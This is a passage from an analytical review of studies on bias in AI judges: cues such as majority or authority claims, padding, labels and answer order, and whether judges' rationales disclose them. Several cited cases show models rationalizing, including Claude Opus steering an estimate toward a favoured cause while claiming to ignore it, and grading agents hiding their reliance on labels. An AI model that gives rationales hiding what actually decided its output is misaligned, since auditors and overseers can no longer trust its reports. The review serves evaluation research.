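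The researchers concluded that reasoning models were more robust on factual questions, while non-reasoning models were more robust on preference pairs. The pattern is less consistent across individual models. The next table shows accuracy on the two data sets the researchers considered most vulnerable, averaged over the three phrases and over the three supporting texts. The two GPT-5 models belong to the same series, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed exactly how they are related.

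| Judge | Truthy, phrase | Truthy, supporting text | Chemistry, phrase | Chemistry, supporting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34 | 51 | 62 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 67 | 55 | 79 | 83 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 47 | 53 | 53 | 33 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 74 | 60 | 88 | 32 |
| GPT-5 chat | 74 | 60 | 78 | 65 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 77 | 70 | 89 | 62 |

The reasoning model was more accurate than its counterpart in ten of twelve comparisons, and behind by three points or less in the other two. All three reasoning models beat their counterparts on Truthy, which is classed as a subjective task in the benchmark. These figures measure accuracy with the cue present, so a reasoning model could still have changed more of its verdicts in response to the cue. Even so, a developer judging text with these cues would have done better with the reasoning model in most cases.

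The figures deserve some caution because the results for individual models don't always match the group averages. For the repeated "wait" on Truthy, reasoning models average 57% in one set of results and 67% in another.

Robustness to THEATER's cues rose steadily with size in Qwen 2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, but only a little in the distilled R1 models, from 7 to 70 billion. The 32B distilled model was about as accurate as Qwen 2.5 32B but almost 15 points less robust. DeepSeek built its 32B model on Qwen 2.5, so this gap is the study's best evidence that training a model to reason can make its verdicts less stable. The distilled models are weaker evidence about size, because DeepSeek built the 70B one on Llama.

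### Answers that a judge can check

The same judge can be swayed easily on one task and hardly at all on another. Changing the position of the correct answer shifted R1's accuracy by 25 points on Emerton. But on ten-option chemistry questions, R1 was right 92% of the time when the correct option came first and 91% when it came last, while V3 was right 57% and 37% of the time. R1 can solve most of the chemistry problems, and once it has the answer, the order of the options hardly matters.

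The average results for THEATER's supporting texts show a similar split. On chemistry, both groups started with an accuracy of 76% to 78%. When a text supporting the wrong answer was added, accuracy fell to between 39% and 43% for non-reasoning models and to between 55% and 59% for reasoning models. On Truthy, both groups started at about 64% and stayed within five points of each other after the text was added. The starting figures come from the test with a fixed answer order, so the size of each fall is approximate.

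QwQ-32B is an exception. It resisted the inserted phrases well on chemistry, but it was no better than Qwen 2.5 32B when a text argued for the wrong answer. Being able to check an answer doesn't help a judge much if it adopts someone else's reasoning.

Authority is another exception. R1 lost almost nothing when an invented citation followed a wrong answer in a preference pair, but it lost 13 points on chemistry questions and 17 on history questions when a professor endorsed a wrong option. The endorsement is the stronger cue because the professor names a particular option as correct, while a citation only makes an answer look better supported. A task with a right answer protects a judge from such cues only when the judge is confident it has found that answer.

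The labels "factual" and "subjective" also don't separate tasks cleanly. Both studies count the Python and Truthy sets as preference data, although Python code can be run and the Truthy pairs are about factual accuracy. Majority claims did less damage on these two sets (19 and 17 points on average) than on Orca (26) or Emerton (38). This fits the idea that judges are less easily swayed when they can check more of the answer, even within tasks that researchers call subjective.

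When a task has no correct answer to check, AI judges can have preferences that people don't share. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning and non-reasoning models. An AI judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while people preferred it only 55.2% of the time. The judge's preference was partly linked to surface style, although the same method had agreed well with human ratings of earlier stories. The experiment compared reasoning and non-reasoning models as writers, not as judges, so it doesn't show that a reasoning judge would have a stronger preference.

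### How this fits with the thinking-mode results

In the Qwen3 experiment by Jayarao and colleagues, switching thinking on made the 4B judge steadier when the researchers claimed majority support for the wrong answer or padded it. The result for majority claims doesn't really conflict with the results for reasoning models, because R1 was also steadier than V3, regardless of the stated conclusion. A claim about what 90% of people think is separate from the answer, so a judge that works through the answer has a chance to set that claim aside.

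The findings conflict on length. Of the 17 length items in BiasBench, R1 got 10 right and V3 got 15, while QwQ-32B got 9 and Qwen 2.5 32B got 12. The type of length tested may explain part of the difference between the studies. Jayarao and colleagues padded wrong answers with redundant sentences, and only on items whose answers could be verified. A judge that solves a maths problem can reject a wrong solution however long it is. On BiasBench, the judge has to notice that an impressive answer doesn't quite do what the user asked. A careful human reader can clearly see which answer is right, but the judge can't find it by calculation.

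Differences in training may explain more, because the models in a matched pair were trained differently, unlike the two modes of one model. The two solid drops on BiasBench were for R1 and QwQ-32B, which came out in January and March 2025. The later Qwen3 Thinking models, which are more closely related to the judge that Jayarao and colleagues tested, scored only three or four items below their partners. The cause could therefore be how DeepSeek and Alibaba trained those early models rather than reasoning itself. Running BiasBench on one model with thinking on and off would help settle this.

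Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, which may not teach them to assess someone else's argument. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* found that reasoning models often accepted solutions that reached a correct answer by invalid steps. When the researchers altered the models' internal representation of the final answer, the verdicts flipped, which indicates that they depended on the answer and not on the steps. The researchers concluded that this kind of training rewards models for producing and confirming reasoning that leads to correct answers, but not for evaluating the reasons. A judge that relies on the final answer would do well on chemistry questions but would have little basis for comparing two pieces of advice, since there may be no single correct answer.

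Persuasive reasoning can also sway models that don't reason, though. Tu and colleagues tested judges that had to answer without any reasoning of their own, and a capable model's mistaken chain of thought still misled those judges.

Training on misleading examples can reduce a judge's preference for attractive wrong answers. Park and colleagues made 8,504 training pairs in which the wrong answer contained a serious error but had qualities that judges tend to like. They got many of the wrong answers by having GPT-4 answer a slightly different question, while a weaker model answered the real one. They discarded pairs that two existing judges already got right. Training Llama 3 8B on ordinary human preferences alone raised its average on LLMBar's adversarial pairs from 44.8% to 63.7%. Adding the misleading pairs improved its results in every category of the three benchmarks and significantly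 raised its score on BiasBench. This training did not teach the model to produce a long chain of thought.

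## Does longer reasoning help, or does its content matter more?

The content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length. Extra reasoning makes judges more accurate on problems they can solve, but it did not reliably make them less biased on decisions with no checkable answer. Changing what a judge reasons about had much larger effects. DeepSeek-R1 made 28 mistakes on the 80 items of BiasBench, the test of attractive wrong answers, but two when it first wrote a plan with guidance from the researchers. A general instruction to watch for bias helped less consistently.

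### Measuring the dose

Psychologists often explain human biases as errors of fast, intuitive judgment that slower deliberation can correct. If the same were true of reasoning models, their biases should shrink as they reason for longer. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases:

- anchoring, where a number in the prompt pulls an estimate towards it
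- framing, where describing the same options as gains or losses changes the choice
- loss aversion, where a loss weighs more than an equal gain
- escalation of commitment, where past investment keeps someone on a failing course
- availability, where easily remembered cases seem more common than they are
- confirmation bias, where evidence for an existing belief counts for more

Framing is the closest of these to a style cue. Every scenario had a control version and a version with the manipulation, and the models answered each by picking an option on a 7-point or 11-point scale. Kraishan's bias score is

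s = d × (T − C)/(n − 1).

*T* and *C* are the average option numbers over ten runs with and without the manipulation, and *n* is the number of options. The sign *d* is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction expected of people. If a model's average moves from 4 to 5.6 on an 11-point scale, in the expected direction, it scores 0.16. The absolute value of *s* is the model's susceptibility.

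Kraishan made 12,350 calls to seven models from four families and compared each reasoning model with a non-reasoning version or sibling. The reasoning models were slightly more susceptible in all four families. The average difference was +0.031, on scores of roughly 0.25 to 0.30. A gap that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time (p = .157). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.010 to +0.074, so any benefit from reasoning on these scenarios is probably small.

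Kraishan varied the amount of reasoning by setting limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and recorded how many tokens each model used. No model's susceptibility reliably fell as it used more tokens. But the limits often had little effect on how much the models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the three limits, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at all of them. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit and averaged 1,300 to 1,600 tokens at every setting. The experiment therefore fairly compares some reasoning with none in Claude and GPT-5.1, but it can't show what happens when a model reasons for ten times as long.

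The susceptibility measure ignores the sign of *s*, so random variation between runs can only increase it, and Kraishan didn't subtract that variation. A model whose reasoning made its answers more varied would look more biased than it was.

Anchoring was the only bias that clearly ran in the human direction, with an average score of +0.163. Framing averaged −0.336, so wording strongly affected the models' choices, but in the opposite direction from people's. Reasoning for longer didn't reduce either effect. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell in all five scenarios that tested it. The average drop was only 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, and with five scenarios it fell just short of statistical significance (p = .057). This hints that directing a model's attention can reduce anchoring when extra tokens don't, but it isn't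 yet a useful remedy.

These were management decisions rather than judgments of texts. Like the portfolios that Buchanan and Foster used, they often had no correct answer that reasoning could reach.

### Longer reasoning and position bias

*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) reports that in 12 of 13 set-ups, questions with longer reasoning also showed more position bias, even after correction for accuracy. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.41. The set-ups included small models distilled from R1, ordinary models with a chain-of-thought prompt, and the full R1, all tested on multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks.

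This correlation could arise just because hard questions take longer and leave more room for guessing, so the researchers cut reasoning traces off at different points and had the model continue from there. In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, continuations shifted towards an option in a favoured position 16% of the time from early points and 32% of the time from late points. The researchers take this as evidence that bias builds up as the model reasons.

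The truncation test is better evidence than the correlation, but it may not remove the effect of difficulty. The researchers grouped the cuts by how many tokens came before them, and only long traces can be cut late. If most long traces come from hard questions, so do most late cuts. The full R1 had very little position bias overall (a score of 0.019) but more in the quarter of questions where it reasoned longest (0.071), which could be due to either the longer reasoning or the difficulty of the questions.

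Other studies give reasons to treat length as a symptom:

- *The First Impression Problem* (2025) compared models' immediate guesses with the answers they reached by reasoning. When the two differed more, the reasoning was 21% to 42% longer.
- In *Tampered ML* (2026), AI judges compared original research designs with altered ones. Even on items that a judge got right in both orders, several models reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the original came second.
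- *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that wrong answers tended to follow longer reasoning, but the correlations with correctness were only −0.15 to −0.23. Length therefore accounts for about 2% to 5% of the variation.

The *Tampered ML* result matters most here because it comes from a judging task and reverses the usual account. The order of the answers changed how long the judge reasoned, so a correlation between reasoning length and position bias doesn't necessarily mean that length caused the bias. The opposite correlation can also mislead, as in *Value Leakage* (2026), where longer reasoning went with less bias in most models, apparently because they kept reasoning when their first estimate conflicted with their values.

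### How more reasoning can still make a better judge

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, found that judges improved steadily as they generated more reasoning tokens. The judges assessed both the whole answer and each step in it. When the researchers used these judges to pick the best of several answers, they found that using extra computation for judging could improve problem-solving as much as using it to write the answers.

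This result is compatible with the one on position bias, because the two studies make different comparisons. Suppose a judge sees 100 easy pairs and 100 hard ones. With brief reasoning, it gets 90 of the easy pairs and 55 of the hard ones right. With no limit on reasoning, it gets 95 and 70 right, and writes far more on the hard pairs. More reasoning has improved its verdicts on both groups. But within the second run alone, the longest reasoning goes with the worst verdicts, and probably with the most position bias, because the judge is still guessing on some of the hard pairs.

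The studies also measure different things. Kim and colleagues measured how well the judges performed, not whether a cue could change their verdicts. A judge can make fewer mistakes while a larger share of the remaining ones favour one position, and the judge that Chen, Hu and colleagues trained to reason changed in roughly this way. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), where the models also had a definite answer to find, reasoning models were less affected than ordinary ones by the answer's position in a set of documents.

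*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) describes a mechanism that could explain both kinds of result. It tracked models' predictions as they reasoned about pairs of cases that should have received the same answer. As they reasoned, the models became more confident in whichever answer they were already leaning towards. The two cases ended with the same answer when the models had gathered sound evidence, but if a bias had entered the reasoning, further reasoning made the models confident in different answers for the two cases.

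If judges work the same way, an early remark that one answer is "more thorough" could lead to a confident verdict for that answer. The fairness study didn't test judges on style cues, so this is a prediction.

### Length and repeated doubt

*BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the length of reasoning from its content. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In some questions, the context doesn't contain enough information, so the right answer is "unknown". They counted an answer as biased if it was wrong and matched a stereotype.

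Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, labelled six behaviours in the reasoning, such as making assumptions about a group or bringing in outside knowledge. One of these, "overthinking", covers excessive doubt, including returning to the same options more than three times. DeepSeek-V3.2's overthinking labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

In about 125,000 traces from Qwen3 8B and 14B, overthinking was the strongest predictor of a biased answer. Only 0.72% of all answers were biased, but the rate reached 30% when overthinking appeared together with assumptions or outside knowledge about a group. Traces with a lot of doubt are usually long, but Ramineni and colleagues found that length alone couldn't explain the link between overthinking and biased answers.

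That still doesn't show that wavering causes biased answers, since a confusing question may lead a model both to waver and to give a stereotyped answer. Even so, the result suggests that a long trace is less worrying when it works steadily through the evidence than when it keeps returning to the same options.

A second experiment compared the quantity of reasoning with its content more directly. The researchers had smaller models produce eight chains of thought for each question. With a single chain, Llama 3 8B gave biased answers 13.4% of the time. A majority vote over all eight chains lowered this only to 12.4%, despite using eight times as much reasoning. When the vote left out chains that the BIASTRACE method flagged as likely to lead to bias, the rate fell to 7.4%, and accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.3%. Some of this gain may not come from spotting bad reasoning, because the AI judge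 that flagged the chains may have recognised some wrong answers directly. The questions were also about social stereotypes rather than style.

### Deciding what counts before reading the answers

Huang and colleagues tested the content of reasoning in actual judges with a method called PlanJudge. The judge receives an evaluation plan, then follows it to compare the answers. The researchers tried plans they had written by hand, plans the judge wrote itself, and a combination of the two. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on BiasBench.

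| Judge | No plan | Hand-written plan | Judge's own plan | Combined plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.25 | 92.11 | 81.25 | 98.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 65.0 | 75.0 | 81.25 | 97.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 82.5 | 87.5 | 75.0 | 93.59 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 67.5 | 82.5 | 83.75 | 95.0 |

Two of these percentages, 92.11 and 93.59, are impossible with 80 items. They match 70 correct out of 76 and 73 out of 78, so Huang and colleagues seem to have left out a few items. Counting those as mistakes would lower the percentages to 87.5 and 91.25, which wouldn't change the overall result.

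The combined plan almost eliminated the 16-point gap between R1 and V3, which suggests that R1's poor score without a plan came from the criteria it used rather than from long reasoning as such. The plan also improved every judge by 4 to 10 points on LLMBar and slightly on RewardBench, so the judges became harder to mislead without becoming worse at ordinary pairs.

Planning before seeing the answers may help. The printed prompts for writing a plan include the user's question but neither answer, so the judge has to settle its criteria before it sees a long or impressive one. But the judges' own plans were also written before they saw the answers, and those plans didn't help V3. Qwen 2.5 32B got six fewer items right with its own plans, although a difference that small could be chance. R1 and QwQ-32B each got 13 more right, perhaps because reasoning models write better plans or follow them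 more closely. Since having a plan didn't help every judge, the plan's criteria probably matter a good deal.

Huang and colleagues published hand-written plans only for the four categories of RewardBench, and none of these plans names the six biases that BiasBench tests. The plan for ordinary chat would favour many of the wrong answers on BiasBench, because it describes the better response as comprehensive and detailed and the worse one as brief. The researchers presumably used different guidance for BiasBench, and in it they may have told the judge which bias to expect.

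The printed prompts make this more likely. The prompts for the judge's own plan and the combined plan are identical, and both have a space for a task description. Unless one is a misprint, V3's scores of 81.25 and 98.75 must differ because of what the researchers put in that space.

The second step also included an instruction to ignore the length and order of the answers. This may explain some of the improvement over having no plan. It can't explain why combined plans did better than the judges' own plans, because the judges had the same instruction when following either kind.

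PlanJudge is therefore good evidence that the right criteria can nearly eliminate a known weakness, but weaker evidence that planning protects a judge from a cue nobody anticipated.

### Asking a judge to check itself

A self-reflection prompt would be more useful if it worked, because the developer wouldn't need to know which cue to expect. In their study of majority and authority claims, Wang and colleagues told judges to check their reasoning for bias and adjust it if necessary. They compared this with a targeted warning to resist popular opinion and verify claims of authority, and with five worked examples for each bias.

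They tried these prompts on the Truthy preference pairs and the chemistry questions. The claim always supported a wrong answer. The table shows the five judges' average accuracy, in percent.

| Claim and data set | No claim | Claim | Claim, self-reflection | Claim, targeted warning | Claim, worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, Truthy | 64 | 47 | 57 | 66 | 74 |
| Majority, chemistry | 50 | 50 | 58 | 48 | 54 |
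| Authority, Truthy | 65 | 64 | 65 | 66 | 78 |
| Authority, chemistry | 55 | 39 | 55 | 53 | 51 |

Self-reflection restored all the accuracy lost to the professor's endorsement on chemistry, and more than half of the accuracy lost to the majority claim on Truthy. The other two rows are weak evidence about susceptibility, because the claim hadn't lowered average accuracy by more than a point. Wang and colleagues count the eight-point gain on chemistry under a majority claim as a reduction in bias, but it looks more like noise or a general gain in accuracy. R1, for example, rose from 81% to 92% with self-reflection, but it had scored 91% on chemistry in the authority experiment without any prompt or claim.

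The worked examples have a different problem, which is that they could teach a judge that an endorsed answer is usually wrong. In the examples that Wang and colleagues print for these two biases, the majority or the professor is wrong. On Truthy, the worked examples raised accuracy about ten points or more above its level without any claim, which a judge couldn't achieve just by ignoring the claim. Rejecting the endorsed answer would help every time on this test, but it would hurt if the majority were right.

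The researchers concluded that self-reflection works especially well for reasoning models, but the figures for individual judges don't show much of a difference. On chemistry with a professor's endorsement, the two reasoning models gained 9 and 22 points from self-reflection, and the other three gained 6, 14 and 28.

In the THEATER study, Wang and colleagues tried similar prompts against phrases such as "let me think" and against false arguments. Prompting improved accuracy on chemistry by 6% to 10% when the cue was a short phrase. It mostly failed on Truthy, and self-reflection sometimes made judges less accurate. It isn't clear whether reasoning models or other models lost more accuracy. The paper reports losses of up to 8% for reasoning models and 4% for others in one passage, but 6% for reasoning models and 12% for others in a passage that covers only short phrases.

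Self-reflection helped against the majority claim on Truthy, so the lack of a right answer to calculate can't be the whole explanation. A sentence about what 90% of people believe is easy to recognise as a possible source of bias, but "Let me think" looks harmless, so a judge told to look for bias in general may not flag it.

General warnings can also replace one error with another. When Ramineni and colleagues told Qwen3 14B to be aware of bias and rely only on the context, its error rate fell from 1.3% to 0.2% on questions with too little information to answer. But it rose from 11% to 29% on questions where the context gave the answer, mostly because the model answered "unknown". Biased answers became much rarer overall, but overthinking still led to stereotypes. The odds ratio between overthinking and biased answers, which measures how strongly they go together, was about ten times as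 large with the warning as without it.

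## When a cue decides the verdict, does the judge's reasoning say so?

A judge's explanation usually doesn't mention the cue that decided its verdict. When researchers swapped labels such as "new" and "old" between two answers, most judges changed many of their verdicts and never mentioned the label in their explanations. The judges that did mention it were swayed about as much. Judges sometimes disclose more when they write their reasoning before the verdict, but they can also write that they are ignoring a cue that is clearly changing their answer.

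### From hints in questions to labels on answers

A judge's rationale is the explanation it gives for its verdict. A rationale is a rationalization if it justifies the verdict by reasons other than the cue that decided it. For example, a judge might praise an answer's clarity when it chose that answer because the writer was labeled an expert. The acknowledgement rate is the share of rationales that mention the cue.

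Researchers first studied the problem in models that answer questions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added a feature to the prompt that pushed a model towards a particular answer. The model's answers shifted, and the model justified them in its chain of thought without mentioning the feature. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. The reasoning models often followed the hint but rarely acknowledged it in their reasoning.

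Hint tests have since become less informative about whether models disclose what influences them, because recent models often ignore the hints. *Value Leakage* used other kinds of influence and found that every frontier model it tested failed to disclose some of them. Anthropic has reported that its recent Claude models are mostly faithful in their reasoning, but the same models failed most of these newer tests.

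### Labels that change verdicts silently

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested this question on AI judges in *The Silent Judge*. They took 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, they added a sentence labelling each text, for instance one as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950. They then swapped the labels and asked again. Neither judge, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, mentioned a label in any rationale.

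*The Judge Who Never Admits*, by some of the same researchers, extended the test to six judges and more labels. The table shows how five of the judges responded to the labels "new" and "old". The shift is the percentage-point difference between how often a judge picked the first text when it was labeled "new" and when it was labeled "old". GPT-4o picked the first factual answer 72% of the time when it was labeled "new" and 42% when it was labeled "old", a shift of 30 points.

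| Judge | Factual answers, shift | Factual answers, label mentioned | Stories, shift | Stories, label mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on stories and never mentioned the label. GPT-4o's shifts are identical in the two papers, so the later paper probably isn't independent confirmation for that judge.

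Judges that mentioned the cue in their reasoning were no better at resisting it. Gemma and Qwen3 mentioned the dates in about half of their rationales on factual answers, yet the labels swayed them about as much as they swayed GPT-4o and Llama. On stories, Gemma and Qwen3 almost never mentioned the dates, but their verdicts shifted nearly as much as on factual answers.

A judge sometimes has good reason to prefer the newer answer. A scientific explanation from 1950 could well be out of date, and a judge assessing correctness might reasonably take that into account, but its rationale should then mention the date. It is harder to see why a short story would be better because it is new.

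### What an acknowledgement rate can show

The acknowledgement rate covers all rationales, including those for verdicts that the label didn't affect, so a judge that mentioned the label whenever it mattered could still score below 100%. A shift of 30 points means that at least 30 of the 100 pairs got a different winner when the labels moved. If GPT-4o had acknowledged the label's effect in those cases, the label would have appeared in roughly 30% or more of its rationales. It appeared in none, which is clear evidence of rationalization.

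Qwen3's 57% mention rate is harder to interpret. There were enough mentions to cover every pair whose verdict changed with the dates, but the published figures don't show whether they came from those pairs. When the labels were "educated" and "uneducated", Qwen3's verdicts on stories shifted by 74 points, and it mentioned the label in 13% of rationales. Even if all of those mentions came from pairs whose verdicts changed, more than 80% of the rationales for those pairs didn't mention the label.

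A mention doesn't prove influence either. Qwen3 referred to the writer's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its rationales on factual answers, and Gemma did so in 25%, though neither judge's verdicts shifted by more than three points. Perhaps they were only using the label to identify which answer they meant. Gender labels also had little effect, with shifts between −6 and +4 points. Those shifts give a rough idea of how much results can vary by chance, so GPT-4o's 6-point preference for factual answers labeled as written by a human over those labeled as written by a language model may also be due to chance.

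The team concluded that reasoning from closed models mentions cues less often than reasoning from models with downloadable weights. This conclusion is based almost entirely on Gemma and Qwen3, because the reasoning from Llama, the third downloadable model, never mentioned the dates.

### Explanations that come after the verdict

In both papers, the judges had little chance to reason before choosing, because the prompt required the number of the better response first and then a brief reason why it was better. A language model writes from left to right, so the judge had already given its verdict when it started on the reason. Both papers still describe their findings as evidence about chain of thought.

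The experiments therefore show that judges explain their verdicts badly after the fact. They don't show that reasoning before scoring fails to disclose a cue, and none of the judges ran as a reasoning model with a long chain of thought. The prompt also told the judges to consider correctness and clarity, so a judge that gave those reasons was doing what the prompt suggested. Its rationale would still mislead anyone who wanted to know why one answer had won.

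### Does a label change the rationale when the verdict stays the same?

A label might affect what a judge writes without changing its choice. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this with five small judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of their tests, the judge compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so the right verdict was a tie. One label attributed a summary to a language model and the other to older software that extracts sentences from the document. There were five conditions:

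- blind, with no labels
- true, with the labels as first assigned
- flipped, with the labels exchanged
- placebo, with a badge that sounds credible but carries no information
- revealed afterwards, with flipped labels first and the true ones after the verdict

Even the "true" labels were arbitrary for the paraphrases, since a language model wrote both.

To measure drift, the researchers converted each rationale into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, known as an embedding. They compared the rationale under a label with the one from the blind condition, but only for pairs where the verdict was the same. If cos θ is the similarity of the two embeddings, the drift is

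δ = (1 − cos θ)/2.

Identical rationales score 0 and completely opposed ones score 1.

Tapwal and colleagues report drift of 0.75 to 0.81 when labels changed, and conclude that judges substantially rewrote their rationales. Those values look too high for this formula. A drift of 0.75 means a similarity of −0.5, so two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries would have to be close to opposites. Padding a summary under the same direct prompt produced a much more plausible drift of 0.14 to 0.18. The label figures may come from a different measure, such as the share of rationales that changed by more than some threshold.

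With direct verdicts, all the movement under true labels was towards the side the labels favoured, but almost none of the movement under flipped labels was. A judge that followed labels should have followed the flipped ones too. A general drift towards summary 1 would produce the same pattern, because the measure counts a move towards summary 1 as following a true label and a move towards summary 2 as following a flipped one.

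### Writing down the evidence first

Tapwal and colleagues also compared three ways of judging. In the first, the judge gave a direct verdict and a short explanation. In the second, the prompt told it to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, which they call "Proof-Before-Preference", the judge first wrote notes on those four qualities, with supporting quotations. It then had to base its scores and verdict on those notes alone, without changing them.

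The table shows what happened when the researchers padded one of the summaries. Each range covers the five judges.

| Method | Shift towards padded summary, points | Rationales that echo the cue | Drift in rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4 to 11 | 30% to 55% | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Four criteria | 9 to 14 | 48% to 70% | 0.22 to 0.28 |
| Locked evidence | 0 to 2 | 15% to 26% | 0.08 to 0.11 |

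Results for a more confident tone were almost the same. Naming criteria made the judges easier to sway, perhaps because judges can mistake padding for completeness and confidence for fluency. This fits Huang and colleagues' suggestion that judges give length and detail too much credit when they score one quality at a time. The result is weaker evidence about reasoning before a verdict, because the printed prompt for this method, like the direct prompt, has the judge give its verdict before its explanation.

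Locking the evidence made judges much less likely to change their verdicts when the labels changed. Judges first gave a verdict under flipped labels, and then the researchers revealed the true ones. Judges using the direct method changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, while those with locked evidence changed 5% to 22%. Ties may explain some of this difference. Without labels, judges with locked evidence called a tie on 82% to 94% of the pairs, while those giving direct verdicts hardly ever did. But judges using the four criteria also called many ties (71% to 84%) and still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts after the reveal, so a willingness to call ties can't explain the whole difference.

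The lower drift is less impressive than it looks because a judge with locked evidence had to write one sentence that referred to its notes, which left it little room to vary. The printed prompt also shows the labels while the judge is taking notes, so a label could affect which evidence it records. The researchers give no confidence intervals. Because the summaries were equal, the results also can't show whether the method makes a judge too likely to call a tie when one text is better.

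### Reasoning that names the cue and gives in

Some of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces are more open about the cue than the rationales above. In their study of majority claims, Wang and colleagues printed a condensed trace with their own annotations. The judge compared two answers to a question about the passions of Corelli, a fictional captain. Both said music and romance. The first added that this was evident from the context, and the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred the first answer.

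R1's reasoning starts with the observation that the answers contain the same facts and should be judged on completeness. It then cites the 90% as a sign that it has missed something, and it reexamines the answers. This time, it counts the first answer's mention of context as supporting evidence, and the second answer looks unsupported. R1 concludes that the first answer is more comprehensive and that this agrees with the majority.

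Wang and colleagues describe this as an "illusion of independent judgment". That seems too strong for this trace, since R1 mentions the majority twice and any reader could see the influence. The step in between looks like rationalization, because R1 introduces a new standard that happens to favour the popular answer. The trace would count as open in an acknowledgement rate, though R1 still gives the quality of the answer as the reason for its verdict.

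A second trace is even more explicit. On a history question about the emancipation of Russia's serfs, R1 finds evidence against one option, then comes to a Harvard professor's endorsement of it. The trace shows reluctance to contradict the professor, and R1 picks that option while expressing a lack of confidence in it.

These are selected examples, so they can't show how often R1 names a cue. They do show why it matters whether a developer keeps the reasoning. The prompt in the majority test asked for only a letter as the final answer, so someone who saved only the answers would have had no record of the majority claim's influence.

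### Reasoning towards a welcome answer

Reasoning before an answer can also hide an influence, and *Value Leakage* gives the clearest example. The researchers asked models to estimate odd quantities, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. In some prompts, the user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. Other prompts swapped the two causes. The threshold was the model's median estimate from prompts without a bet, so an unbiased model's estimate should fall on the side that benefits the good cause half the time.

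If *p* is the share of estimates that favour the good cause, the bias is 2(*p* − 0.5). Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, so about 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 needed an estimate below 40 million to send the money to the good cause. A summary of its reasoning shows it starting at 54 million and revising its assumptions until it reached 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. Along the way it repeatedly said that it was ignoring the bet and giving its honest estimate. Qwen3.6, by contrast, openly wrote that it should aim for the side that helped the good cause. (The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results aren't a fair ranking.)

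Each of Claude's revisions could pass for an ordinary correction, and the bias is visible only in their direction. The same could happen with a judge that keeps finding new considerations until the favoured answer wins.

Other tests in the study show models choosing a standard after they know which result it will give. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to pick at random between two leisure activities, its choices correlated strongly with its stated preferences (0.82). Giving it a clock reading to use as a source of randomness lowered the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often decided what the number meant after seeing it. With a coin flip, which leaves less room for interpretation, the correlation fell to 0.14. This is another reason to have a judge settle its criteria before it sees the answers, as PlanJudge does.

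### Why long reasoning can look unbiased

In this test, longer reasoning went with less bias. That could happen even if the reasoning caused the bias, because the models tended to reason longer when their first estimate fell on the bad side.

Suppose a model makes 100 estimates, and half of its first guesses favour the good cause. It quickly accepts those 50 and keeps revising the other 50, of which 40 end up favouring the cause too. The short runs then have a bias of 1.0, since all of them favour the cause. The long runs have a bias of only 0.6, since 40 favour it and 10 do not. But the revisions created all of the bias. If the model had always stopped at its first guess, the overall bias would have been zero instead of 0.8.

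Changing the reasoning setting gives a better comparison, because the first guess doesn't determine how much reasoning the researchers allow. Claude models were less biased at higher settings, so more reasoning may have helped them.

### Auditing judges by reading their reasoning

One test in *Value Leakage* involved actual grading. Two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.4), read a file with four answers to each question and had to pick the best one. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the researchers labelled them as the work of four different models. Both agents favoured answers labelled with the names of more capable models. On maths proofs, Claude Code picked the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

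The researchers checked the text that the agents wrote for the user in 1,000 runs. None of it mentioned using the labels or any possible bias. They didn't check the agents' reasoning, which may have been more open.

An auditor who relied on those explanations would have approved both graders. Moving the labels between the same answers reveals the problem, whether or not the judge's reasoning mentions them. Once an auditor knows that a cue affects the verdict, reading the reasoning can help explain how, as in the Corelli trace.

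The auditor can't usually tell whether a cue decided one particular verdict, but can estimate how many verdicts it decided. *Value Leakage* uses

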